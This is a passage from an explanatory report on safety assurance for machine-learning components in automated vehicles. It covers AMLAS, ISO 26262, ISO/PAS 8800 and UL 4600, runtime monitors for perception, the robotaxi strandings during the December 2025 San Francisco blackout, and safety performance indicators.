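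Formal methods can be useful for some learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a collision-avoidance network for drones whose alerts researchers checked with automated provers. For camera images, however, provable properties tend to be of little use. For example, a proof that the network gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is almost no help to an engineer in predicting how the network will perform in rain.

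The requirements are incomplete as well. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often treat requirements as "implicitly encoded in the data", collecting thousands of labelled pictures of pedestrians instead of defining a pedestrian. This is partly unavoidable, because a written rule can describe only part of what people look like. But a dataset contains few examples of rare events, so it specifies the component's behaviour least well in the unusual situations that worry safety engineers.

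Standards committees were at first inclined to exclude machine learning. In *Organization of machine learning based product development*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) note that IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends, recommends against using artificial intelligence. They also cite an analysis by Salay and others, who found that about 70 per cent of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends for software units could be used for machine learning, directly or with changes. However, the analysis did not examine how well those techniques find the faults peculiar to learned components.

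### A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians

Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of all pedestrians but only 60 per cent of those in high-visibility clothing, who make up 1 per cent of the total. A sample of 100,000 pedestrians would give the following results.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Detection rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-visibility clothing | 1,000 | 400 | 60% | 40% |
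| Everyone else | 99,000 | 600 | 99.4% | 60% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 100% |

The detector is about 66 times as likely to miss a road worker in a yellow jacket as to miss anyone else. The overall figure barely reflects this, because leaving the whole group out of the test would raise it only from 99 to 99.4 per cent. In UL's *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala makes the same point about a detector with 95 per cent accuracy, which may be much more or less accurate for a given age group or style of clothing.

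The overall detection rate can even rise while detection gets worse for a small group. If retraining lowers the detection rate for people in high-visibility clothing to 55 per cent and raises it for everyone else to 99.5 per cent, the overall rate improves slightly, to 99.06 per cent. A team that watched only the overall rate would release the new version. The rate also depends on where the cars drive. If a large programme of road works in a city raises the share of people in high-visibility clothing to 5 per cent, the original detector finds only 97.4 per cent of pedestrians.

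Exposing such a problem does not always require more test data. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would include about 100 in high-visibility clothing, and the detector would miss about 40 of them. Those misses are enough to reveal the problem if someone has recorded what each person is wearing. But a test set of this size may be too small for narrower groups. If one pedestrian in 20,000 is a road worker in heavy rain at dusk, most such test sets will contain none.

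### Fitting machine learning into ISO 26262

Radlak and colleagues examined how far ISO 26262 could be applied to learned components without a new standard. ISO 26262 prescribes "work products", the documents and software that each step of development has to produce. They proposed what each affected work product should contain when the function is learned. Their running example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway in daylight.

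Their main change is to treat the dataset as part of the product. The software requirements then cover the amount and kind of data, the road types and weather it must include, and the labelling rules. In the example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third repeats the work for a random 10 per cent of the images. Development of the software unit ends with a frozen model and its data. Nobody may change the model's weights after that. The team then tests the frozen model, checks the quality of the labels, and trains ten models independently to see whether the results are reproducible.

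Once the data counts as part of the product, ordinary safety reviews can find faults in it. Radlak and colleagues illustrate this with invented cases. Two networks meant to back each other up have a similar structure and the same training data, so they are prone to err on the same images. A second set of labels is the first set shifted by a constant offset. A final test shows that the dataset has no winter roads. It also shows that the runtime monitor, which checks the network during operation, cannot recognise winter and lets the driver switch the system on.

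Two work products deal with the period after release. The *field observation instructions*, from Part 7 of ISO 26262, must enable the maker to detect an outdated model, for example by noticing inputs that differ from the training data. They must also state who will process which data, when and how often. The *change management plan*, from Part 8, must assume continual updates instead of a single delivery at the start of production, and list in advance the events that could require an update, such as a new law that makes additional test cases mandatory.

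In the lane-keeping example, feedback enters even earlier, in the safety concept that engineers write before anyone trains a network. The concept requires the car to recognise unfamiliar road scenes and send them to the maker's servers, and requires the maker to update the model and send it back to the car.

Radlak and colleagues call their mapping a preliminary proposal, and nobody had yet validated it by building a complete product from requirements through to road tests. It also relies heavily on engineers to think of what to specify. For example, the requirements specification could include a requirement about high-visibility clothing, but nothing in the mapping would prompt a team to write one.

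### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a more detailed method for one learned component at a time. Its users build a safety case for the component in six stages, alongside its development, and can return to any earlier stage when they find a problem in a later one. The table lists the evidence for each stage, and the last column adds examples of what might force a maker to reopen the stage after release.

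| Stage | Evidence | Reasons to reopen it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, derived from the hazards of the whole system | Cars go faster than the hazard analysis assumed and need to see pedestrians from further away |
| Safety requirements | Measurable limits for performance and robustness, which experts or simulations have validated | Road workers turn out to need a limit of their own |
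| Data | Three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and checks against written data requirements | A new kind of scooter appears that the data lacks |
| Model learning | A log of design decisions and results on internal test data | Adding the right data does not cure the misses |
| Verification | A result for every requirement, on data the developers have not seen | Failures on the road that the tests did not predict |
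| Deployment | Integration tests, checks on assumptions during operation, and a log of erroneous behaviour | Every update of the component |

Much of the difficulty is turning a safety requirement into something a team can measure. Hawkins and colleagues start from the requirement that the component identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The resulting requirements include that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would fit, and that the component identify people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

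The detector in the earlier example would easily pass that last test. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and also require robustness across "dimensions of variation" such as lighting and a person's pose. A team will discover the detector's weakness if it lists clothing among these dimensions, but it can follow the method conscientiously, leave clothing out and miss the problem.

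The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the data has no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and require the team to explain why the remaining gaps do not matter. Each explanation is a claim about the real world that field records can show to be wrong.

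If developers see an image that the network gets wrong, they can add it to the training set and find a model that gets it right without fixing the general weakness behind the error, so the verification team keeps its data secret from them. The same problem arises with field feedback. Once the recording of a road incident is in the training data, the maker needs new examples of the same kind to show that the correction worked.

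After release, the system has to monitor the component's inputs and outputs and the assumptions behind its safety case, and it needs a planned response for when an assumption fails. In one example, a pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A driverless car would need a different response, such as finding a safe place to stop.

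AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. It also takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for not fully exploring how arguments about a learned component fit into a safety case for the system. The AMLAS guidance does explicitly record the assumption that the requirements passed down to the component are correct. But if a requirement is badly chosen, even a faultless AMLAS argument gives little assurance of safety, and that risk has to be addressed outside the method.

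### ISO/PAS 8800 and the dataset as a safety document

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related uses of AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still governs the complete vehicle function and conventional code, such as the software that prepares a camera image.

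The document concentrates on how a maker should build an assurance argument for its own project, and it does not set a required accuracy. ISO's introduction explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a component that detects stop signs. Hazard analysis first gives a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this, engineers derive a requirement to detect the sign in 95 per cent of frames when it is within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to about 1 per cent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. They translate all three requirements into a single score for the network, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across stated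 ranges of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage. Finally, they write requirements for the data that they can trace back to the safety requirements, which restores the traceability lost at the network's design.

This evidence still consists of averages. The same sign appears in many successive frames. If misses are independent, a detector that finds a sign in 95 per cent of frames has about a one in ten trillion chance of missing it in ten frames in a row. If misses are not independent, the same 95 per cent could mean that the detector finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, which is faded or half behind a tree. The requirement as worded allows both cases. Hawkins cautions that anyone who combines several requirements in one score has to understand how each of them affects it.

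Hawkins's use case shows how a team can satisfy a data requirement without solving the problem behind it. The vehicle is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The team removes images of signs that do not exist in Britain, which meets the requirement that every sign in the data be British, but the dataset still lacks British signs that Germany does not have and does not show signs as they appear when traffic keeps left. The team also finds too few examples of certain wildlife warnings, and merges them into one class to balance the dataset. A later failure on one of those signs could then be hidden by the class average, much like the road workers in the 99 per cent figure. The use case is only an illustration, but a real team under time pressure might well take similar short cuts.

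ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the life cycle of datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through design, collection, verification and validation to maintenance. According to Hawkins, the life cycle must let the maker keep developing the dataset when safety requirements change or when deployment reveals insufficiencies. A separate clause covers measures during operation. ISO's table of contents lists periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, collection of field data, evaluation of the risk it reveals, and countermeasures, which may include retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that a maker should use insufficiencies found during operation as one input when deriving its AI safety requirements, so a field finding may lead the maker to revise those requirements.

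How far back the maker has to go depends on the cause. Skoglund and colleagues say it may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the model's design. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) similarly distinguishes a sign the model failed to learn because few training images showed it from one it failed to learn because of how the developers trained it. If the detector misses road workers because the data has hardly any, the maker should collect more. If the data already has thousands, adding similar examples may not help, and the maker has to look at the training. In either case, the maker should also write a requirement for detecting road workers, because otherwise the weakness may return unnoticed in the next version.

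Skoglund and colleagues applied the standard to a simpler component, a network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, uncontrollable overheating. They added a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block the network's dangerous outputs. If this "safety cage" can handle every dangerous failure, the network itself needs far less proof of safety. There is no such simple check for pedestrian detection, because a monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself to notice that a perception network had missed one. As in perception, the battery network's training data reflects the conditions in which it was collected, so Skoglund and colleagues want continuous monitoring in service to verify that the assumptions made in training still hold.

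Werling and colleagues make the more basic criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the maker has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The older standards are supposed to provide this breakdown, but Werling and colleagues say it has not been done for automated driving. The stop-sign example partly supports them, because getting from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95 per cent of frames requires assumptions about speed, braking, frame rate and how many detections the car waits for before it acts. Madala likewise calls it an open question how to derive acceptable performance for a model from the acceptance criteria for the vehicle. If the breakdown is wrong, a component can meet all its requirements and the car can still be not safe enough.

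### Learned components under UL 4600

UL 4600 addresses this gap by starting from the whole vehicle, and it covers machine learning in the same safety case as everything else. The evidence for a learned detector includes the rates of missed objects and false reports described earlier.

An overall miss rate of 1 per cent would count as one of those two measurements. Whether it is good enough depends on the argument that uses it, and the independent assessor should challenge an argument that treats all pedestrians as alike. The standard's long lists of prompts make it somewhat more likely that a team will think of a poorly detected group before release. The lists cannot cover every such group, so the feedback requirements matter a great deal for learned components. If the safety case contains a claim about detecting road workers, the maker can attach a safety performance indicator to it. If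 field data then shows that the product detects only 60 per cent of road workers, that claim is false, and other claims that relied on the same dataset may be false too.

A maker can combine these documents, using AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the component is safe and UL 4600 to argue that the vehicle is safe. The weak point will usually be the number carried over from the component argument to the vehicle argument.

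### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication, according to its status record. ISO's list of new work items for that month includes proposals for two successors as publicly available specifications, but ISO has since registered both as projects for a series of standards called ISO 8800. Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts. Part 2 will set the safety life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Until these appear, the 2024 document remains the one to use.

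A parallel effort covers all industries. In January 2024, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report also known as TR 5469. It surveys how AI is used inside safety functions, how conventional safety functions are used to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and how AI is used to develop safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of the report's framework to road vehicles. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the survey into requirements, and BSI, the British standards body, says the series will include specific details on machine learning.

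The ISO/IEC series on functional safety and AI systems is not finished. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the first part, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. Makers can follow the drafts but cannot yet base a safety case on a final text.

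### End-to-end systems

The examples so far concern components with one job, such as finding pedestrians or reading signs. In an end-to-end system, a single model does the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Radlak and colleagues excluded such systems from their mapping. ISO/PAS 8800 applies in principle, since it is not restricted to particular methods or vehicle functions, but much of the evidence described above is hard to produce for an end-to-end system. The model may have no separate detection step, and so no detection rate for road workers. The maker can instead stage encounters with people in high-visibility clothing and measure whether the car slows down and how much room it leaves. Each trial tests perception, planning and control together, at one speed and on one road layout.

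Japan raised the subject of end-to-end systems in an October 2026 proposal to the United Nations informal working group on automated driving systems, which met in Sydney that month. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan is concerned that outsiders have little insight into how these systems reach their decisions, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that accident investigators will struggle to find root causes. Japan did not propose new rules yet. It plans to identify and discuss the main issues, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, before amending the UN provisions.

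Engineers can partly solve the reproducibility problem. Madala points out that they can make a learned model computationally deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, even if that output is wrong. They can then replay a crash exactly, as long as the car has recorded everything the model received, including earlier frames if the model has a memory. Repeating the event on a test track is harder, because even slightly different light changes the input.

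Finding the root cause of a crash is harder with a single model than with a modular system. In a modular system, investigators can check whether the detector reported the pedestrian, whether the tracking software kept track of her and whether the planner chose to brake. Each answer narrows down which component, dataset or requirement needs to change. With a single model, they may know only which images led to which steering command. The maker could also train the model to output a list of objects, but unless the driving depends on that list, the model can list the objects correctly and still drive wrongly. Testing before release also takes less effort when the parts are separate. BMW's estimate for braking in traffic jams combined the error rates of three sensors, which a maker can't do if it can test only the complete system.

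Japan's paper also lists advantages of end-to-end systems. They can respond more flexibly to traffic situations, and they depend less on high-definition maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. Both properties could plausibly help with novel situations. In Hawkins's stop-sign use case, the perception software reduces the scene to labelled boxes and stores them in a database of limited capacity, which has to merge or discard some objects. The planner cannot react to anything lost in this process, and a strange object that fits none of the labels is likely to be lost. A model that goes straight from images to driving can in principle use everything in view. It might slow down for a person on one side of the road and a straining dog on the other, even though nobody defined a category for leashes. A car that relies less on maps should also cope better when road works have changed the street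 since the last survey.

These are reasons to expect an end-to-end model to handle novelty better, but they are not evidence that it does. Such a model also learns from data, so Skoglund and colleagues' warning about unpredictable behaviour in rare conditions applies to it as much as to a detector. A fair comparison would count new types of failure per mile for both designs, on roads where neither has trained. If the end-to-end system did better, its maker would still have to weigh that advantage against a slower feedback loop, because each failure would give the engineers less information.

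## Recognising during operation that conditions have changed

Engineers can study a failure only after it has happened, so a driverless car also needs to notice while driving when it meets conditions its makers did not plan for. The most basic task is to stay within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system's safety guarantees may not hold outside the ODD.

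Koopman and Widen describe what can happen when neither the machine nor its driver reliably keeps it within the ODD. Cars running Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. In all these crashes, the system did not enforce its ODD and did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. The eventual recall did not concern a single reproducible defect. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on, and Koopman and Widen think that recognising an exit from the ODD is even harder than stopping safely afterwards.

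### Sudden exits, unfamiliar objects and slow change

Heavy rain is a foreseen exit from the ODD, even on a day with a sunny forecast. The developers knew that it would sometimes rain heavily, so they could set a limit and fit a sensor to check it. The car can detect this change on its own within seconds.

Unforeseen objects and events are harder to recognise because nobody has set a limit for them. Koopman and Widen give the example of the yellow tape around an emergency scene. A learned component may correctly classify the tape as a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no danger in a collision, but miss that it means "keep out". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish objects that belong to no category the model knows from familiar objects that look unusual. A dog belongs to the first group if the training data had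 no category for dogs. An overturned truck belongs to the second, as does a pedestrian in a winter coat if the detector was trained only on summer images. A backup camera does not help with the truck or the pedestrian, because the image is not faulty.

Slow changes and rare problems are harder to detect from one car's data than from a fleet's. If a camera mounting loosens over several months, each day's images look almost the same as the previous day's. A new type of delivery vehicle might make robotaxis brake hard once in 10,000 miles. A car that drives 150 miles a day would brake this way about once every two months, too rarely to reveal a pattern, but a fleet of 1,000 would record about 15 cases a day. Comparing cars also helps identify the cause. If one car detects pedestrians later than others on the same street, its sensors are probably worn or dirty, but if every car starts doing so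 in the same week, the street or the software has changed. Safety performance indicators can track braking and detection figures like these across the fleet.

Some changes do not show up in the sensor data. If a city starts requiring cars to give way to buses that are leaving a stop, the buses look the same as before, but the correct response has changed. Someone has to tell the manufacturer about the rule or notice that the fleet is breaking it.

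### Four kinds of runtime monitor

Runtime monitors can trigger a safe response as soon as a check fails. Four methods are relevant here.

| Method | Inputs | Output | How engineers evaluate it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Position, map, time, and readings of weather and light | Whether the car is within each limit | Test trips that cross the limits, with a count of late and missed detections | It covers only conditions that someone listed and a sensor can measure |
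| Out-of-distribution detection | Sensor data, or the network's internal activity | A score for how much the input differs from the training data | Labelled examples, with rates of detection and false alarms | It flags harmless oddities and passes errors on ordinary inputs |
| Plausibility check | Detections from several sensors, or from successive images | A warning when they conflict | Recordings and simulations with deliberate faults | It misses errors that all the inputs share |
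| Forecasting of a safety metric | Recent outputs of the component, recent values of the metric, and the driving conditions | A range of likely values in the near future | Comparison of forecasts with what then happened | It can be wrong in situations unlike those in its own training data |

ODD checks are the simplest, but a car can pass them and still be unable to handle what is in front of it. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even though the detector may never have learned to recognise that sign. The car would still pass an ODD check that confirms it is in Europe, on a permitted road and in good light.

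Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch the rare sign by measuring how unusual the image is. However, Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. Even on familiar data, the best model in their survey for a standard image-classification benchmark was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. A monitor also cannot simply rely on the network's own confidence score, because the network may be over-confident.

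In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures for judging any monitor: the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation lost to its alarms. They tried two simple novelty detectors on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using test photographs that included altered lighting. Judging by their figures, one detector flagged 57 per cent of the network's wrong answers, but also 45 per cent of its right ones. The other flagged 23 per cent of each, which is no better than picking photographs at random. They built these detectors to demonstrate the measures, so better ones certainly exist, but the example shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

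Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor in simulated driving. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, rain, sun flare and other faults. The monitor raised an alarm if the image lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly between frames. It seemed to work well on individual frames, catching about three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly flagging about 9 per cent of the correct frames. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut the time the car spent driving by 80 per cent. The first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If 9 per cent of frames trigger a false alarm independently of one another, the first one comes after about a dozen of the run's 220 frames.

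Plausibility checks can also compare different sensors. If lidar reports a solid object where the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. In BMW's example, the three sensors would have disagreed at most three times in 1,000 encounters. Those are the less dangerous cases, because at least one sensor detected the pedestrian. If every sensor misses the pedestrian, their readings agree and the check raises no alarm.

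All these checks look for errors, although many errors do no harm. If a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, it will still keep its distance. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) therefore describes a monitor that forecasts a safety metric instead. One of the paper's two simulated cases is an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The metric is the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus 5, so it is −1 at 4 metres, and the aircraft breaks the requirement when the metric reaches zero. The monitor predicts a range of future values and uses the pessimistic end, so it can raise an alarm when the most likely value is still −1, if a value above zero is plausible enough.

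Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models on this case and on a lane-keeping car. A temporal fusion transformer, a type of neural network, was the most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react. The method does not need access to the monitored component's internals, which is useful when a supplier keeps its design secret. A forecast can also take into account the driving situation, which affects how much error the car can tolerate.

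However, the forecast relies on recent values of the safety metric. An aircraft can calculate its distance from the centreline by satellite positioning, independently of the camera, but a car has no independent measurement of its distance to a pedestrian whom all its sensors have missed. Forecasting is therefore better suited to lane keeping than to detecting unforeseen objects.

### Why most novelty alarms are false

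Suppose 1 scene in 100,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 per cent of novel scenes and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Over ten million scenes, the detector would produce the following alarms.

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | 499,995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 500,090 |

Only about 1 alarm in 5,300 is caused by a novel scene. If the car assesses one scene per second, it raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average and meets a novel scene once in 28 hours of driving. The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory test where half of the scenes were novel, because 95 per cent of its alarms would then be correct.

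For half of its alarms on the road to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm in no more than about 1 in 105,000 ordinary scenes. Engineers can test this because ordinary scenes are plentiful. If the detector raised no alarm in 300,000 independent ordinary scenes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000. They cannot measure the detection rate nearly as well, because they have to choose the novel examples themselves and the next novelty on the road may be nothing like them.

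Waiting for several alarms in a row also helps if the errors are independent. If the car reacts only after three alarms in a row, it still catches 86 per cent of novel scenes that last long enough to set off three, and about 1 reaction in 16 is justified. But the errors are often not independent. If an unusual but harmless advertisement on a bus sets off the detector, it will probably keep doing so while the bus is in view.

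A weak alarm can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. With 1 real alarm in 5,300, a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than 5,300 times the harm done by a false response. Briefly easing off the accelerator might meet that test, but blocking a lane for ten minutes probably would not, so a car needs stronger evidence before stopping than before slowing down.

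### Slowing, asking for help and stopping

Slowing down gives the car more time to interpret a scene and reduces the force of any collision, but some hazards remain dangerous at low speed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and carried on at reduced speed. The fault was in how the car responded to the hazard it had detected. Waymo added restrictions the same day for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, and decided on a recall four days later. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026) listed up to 3,791 driving systems as affected and said the remedy was still under development.

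A car can get help from a remote assistant only if it has a working connection and someone is free to answer. If either is missing, the car can only wait or try to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, or by stopping in its lane if it can't pull over. Despite the term, a stopped car can still pose a significant risk, depending on where it stops and who needs to get past.

A third experiment by Guerin and colleagues, on emergency landings by drones, shows how excessive caution can leave only a bad option. A monitor checked possible landing sites and rejected those that looked unsafe. It removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged site by site, but only about a third when judged by where the drone actually came down. When the monitor rejected every site, including good ones, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was.

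### The San Francisco strandings

Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported in 2023, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the busiest emergency services in the country. That year's mass strandings of robotaxis led Koopman and Widen to ask what would happen if a disaster knocked out communications or cut power to traffic lights. They got a partial answer on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E blacked out nearly a third of the city.

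Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that it had detected dark signals from noon that day. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

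KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. As a rough calculation, if each request takes half a minute, 70 operators can answer 140 a minute. If every car makes one request an hour, they receive only 50 a minute. But if 829 of the cars, the number that Waymo had in the affected area at some point that day, each start making a request every five minutes, the total rises to about 200 a minute. The queue then grows by about 60 requests a minute until many of the cars are standing still. Each car's request is reasonable, but the queue forms because hundreds of cars are unsure for the same reason at the same time.

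Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. Some cars must have stopped more than once, but some accounts, including KQED's and one by the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo pointed out that not all the stops were at dark signals, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. In 62 cases, Waymo staff or tow trucks had to collect the car.

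The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), cites 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car blocked firefighters arriving at the substation fire, another blocked a unit on its way to a different fire, and a third delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves, while the city found at least four and thought its records missed others.

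SFMTA accepted that it could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quoted William Riggs, an engineering professor who defended the company's performance. But particular cars were in the way of the ambulance and the two fire crews, so general congestion does not explain those delays.

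Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and reports to the city peaked afterwards, between 6 and 8 pm. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, observed that operators may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Koopman and Widen had suggested a rule that robotaxis avoid a street where another has already got stuck, which could prevent some of these jams.

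Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It gave the cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they need less help at dark signals. It also introduced an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals across the fleet, which can reveal a problem that each car detects only as a single broken traffic light. With such an alert, the company might have acted before the queue grew. At a city hearing in March 2026, however, Waymo's representatives would not say how many staff they had added for surges, or commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" messages to their software.

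Waymo had a warning about its hotline six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. If Waymo had treated this as evidence that its emergency support could not cope with a surge, it could have strengthened the hotline before the blackout.

Better handling of dark signals also does not prevent mass strandings from other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, and raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing after an earthquake. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. A maker cannot predict every cause, but it can plan to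 have enough people to answer calls and move cars when many stop at once.

### Rules on leaving the ODD

UL 4600 requires the maker to justify stops in a traffic lane when unforecast snow takes the car outside its ODD, and the same reasoning applies to a power cut. The standard counts remote assistance as part of the "item", so the maker should also show that this assistance can handle requests from hundreds of cars at once. The standard sets no maximum number or length of stops, so it is largely up to the assessor to challenge an argument that treats each stop as an isolated event.

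California regulates the ODD more directly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves each driverless service's ODD and publishes a description of it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that the DMV approved an expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, and that the company then submitted an updated passenger safety plan to the utilities commission. The commission also collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the December totals voluntarily. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of stops to be public, and wants operators to write emergency plans and test them with the city. A state law, AB 1777, required operators to have a phone line by July 2026 that lets first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

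The DMV can also narrow an ODD. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into such zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo also limited its freeway driving in other states and soon afterwards announced a recall that covered closed freeway lanes, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The cars had failed to recognise a closure from cones, signs and context, which is hard to do. To comply with the ban, a car only has to identify freeways, which is easy because they are marked on its map. However, closures on ordinary streets remain within the ODD.

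## Safety performance indicators: tying field data to the safety case

California's DMV removed freeways from Waymo's ODD after the company's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. One incursion could be bad luck, but enough of them are evidence that the cars cannot recognise a closure. UL 4600 requires makers to set limits in advance for metrics such as the number of incursions, and to link each limit to a claim in the safety case. Metrics with these linked limits are called safety performance indicators (SPIs).

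### What makes a metric an SPI

UL 4600 at first defined SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, objected that this was so general that people were tempted to use the term for measurements with little bearing on safety. The standard now contains their narrower definition, which Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) quote in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. It says that the comparison of a metric with a threshold must "condition a claim in a safety case", and that the metric's value must be measured, not derived from theory. If the comparison is false, the SPI is violated and the claim is false too.

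A metric that lacks either a threshold or a link to a claim in the safety case is an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI), not a safety performance indicator (SPI). Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may be unrelated to how often the car crashes. A camera's miss rate is also only a KPI until the maker sets a threshold for it and ties it to a claim.

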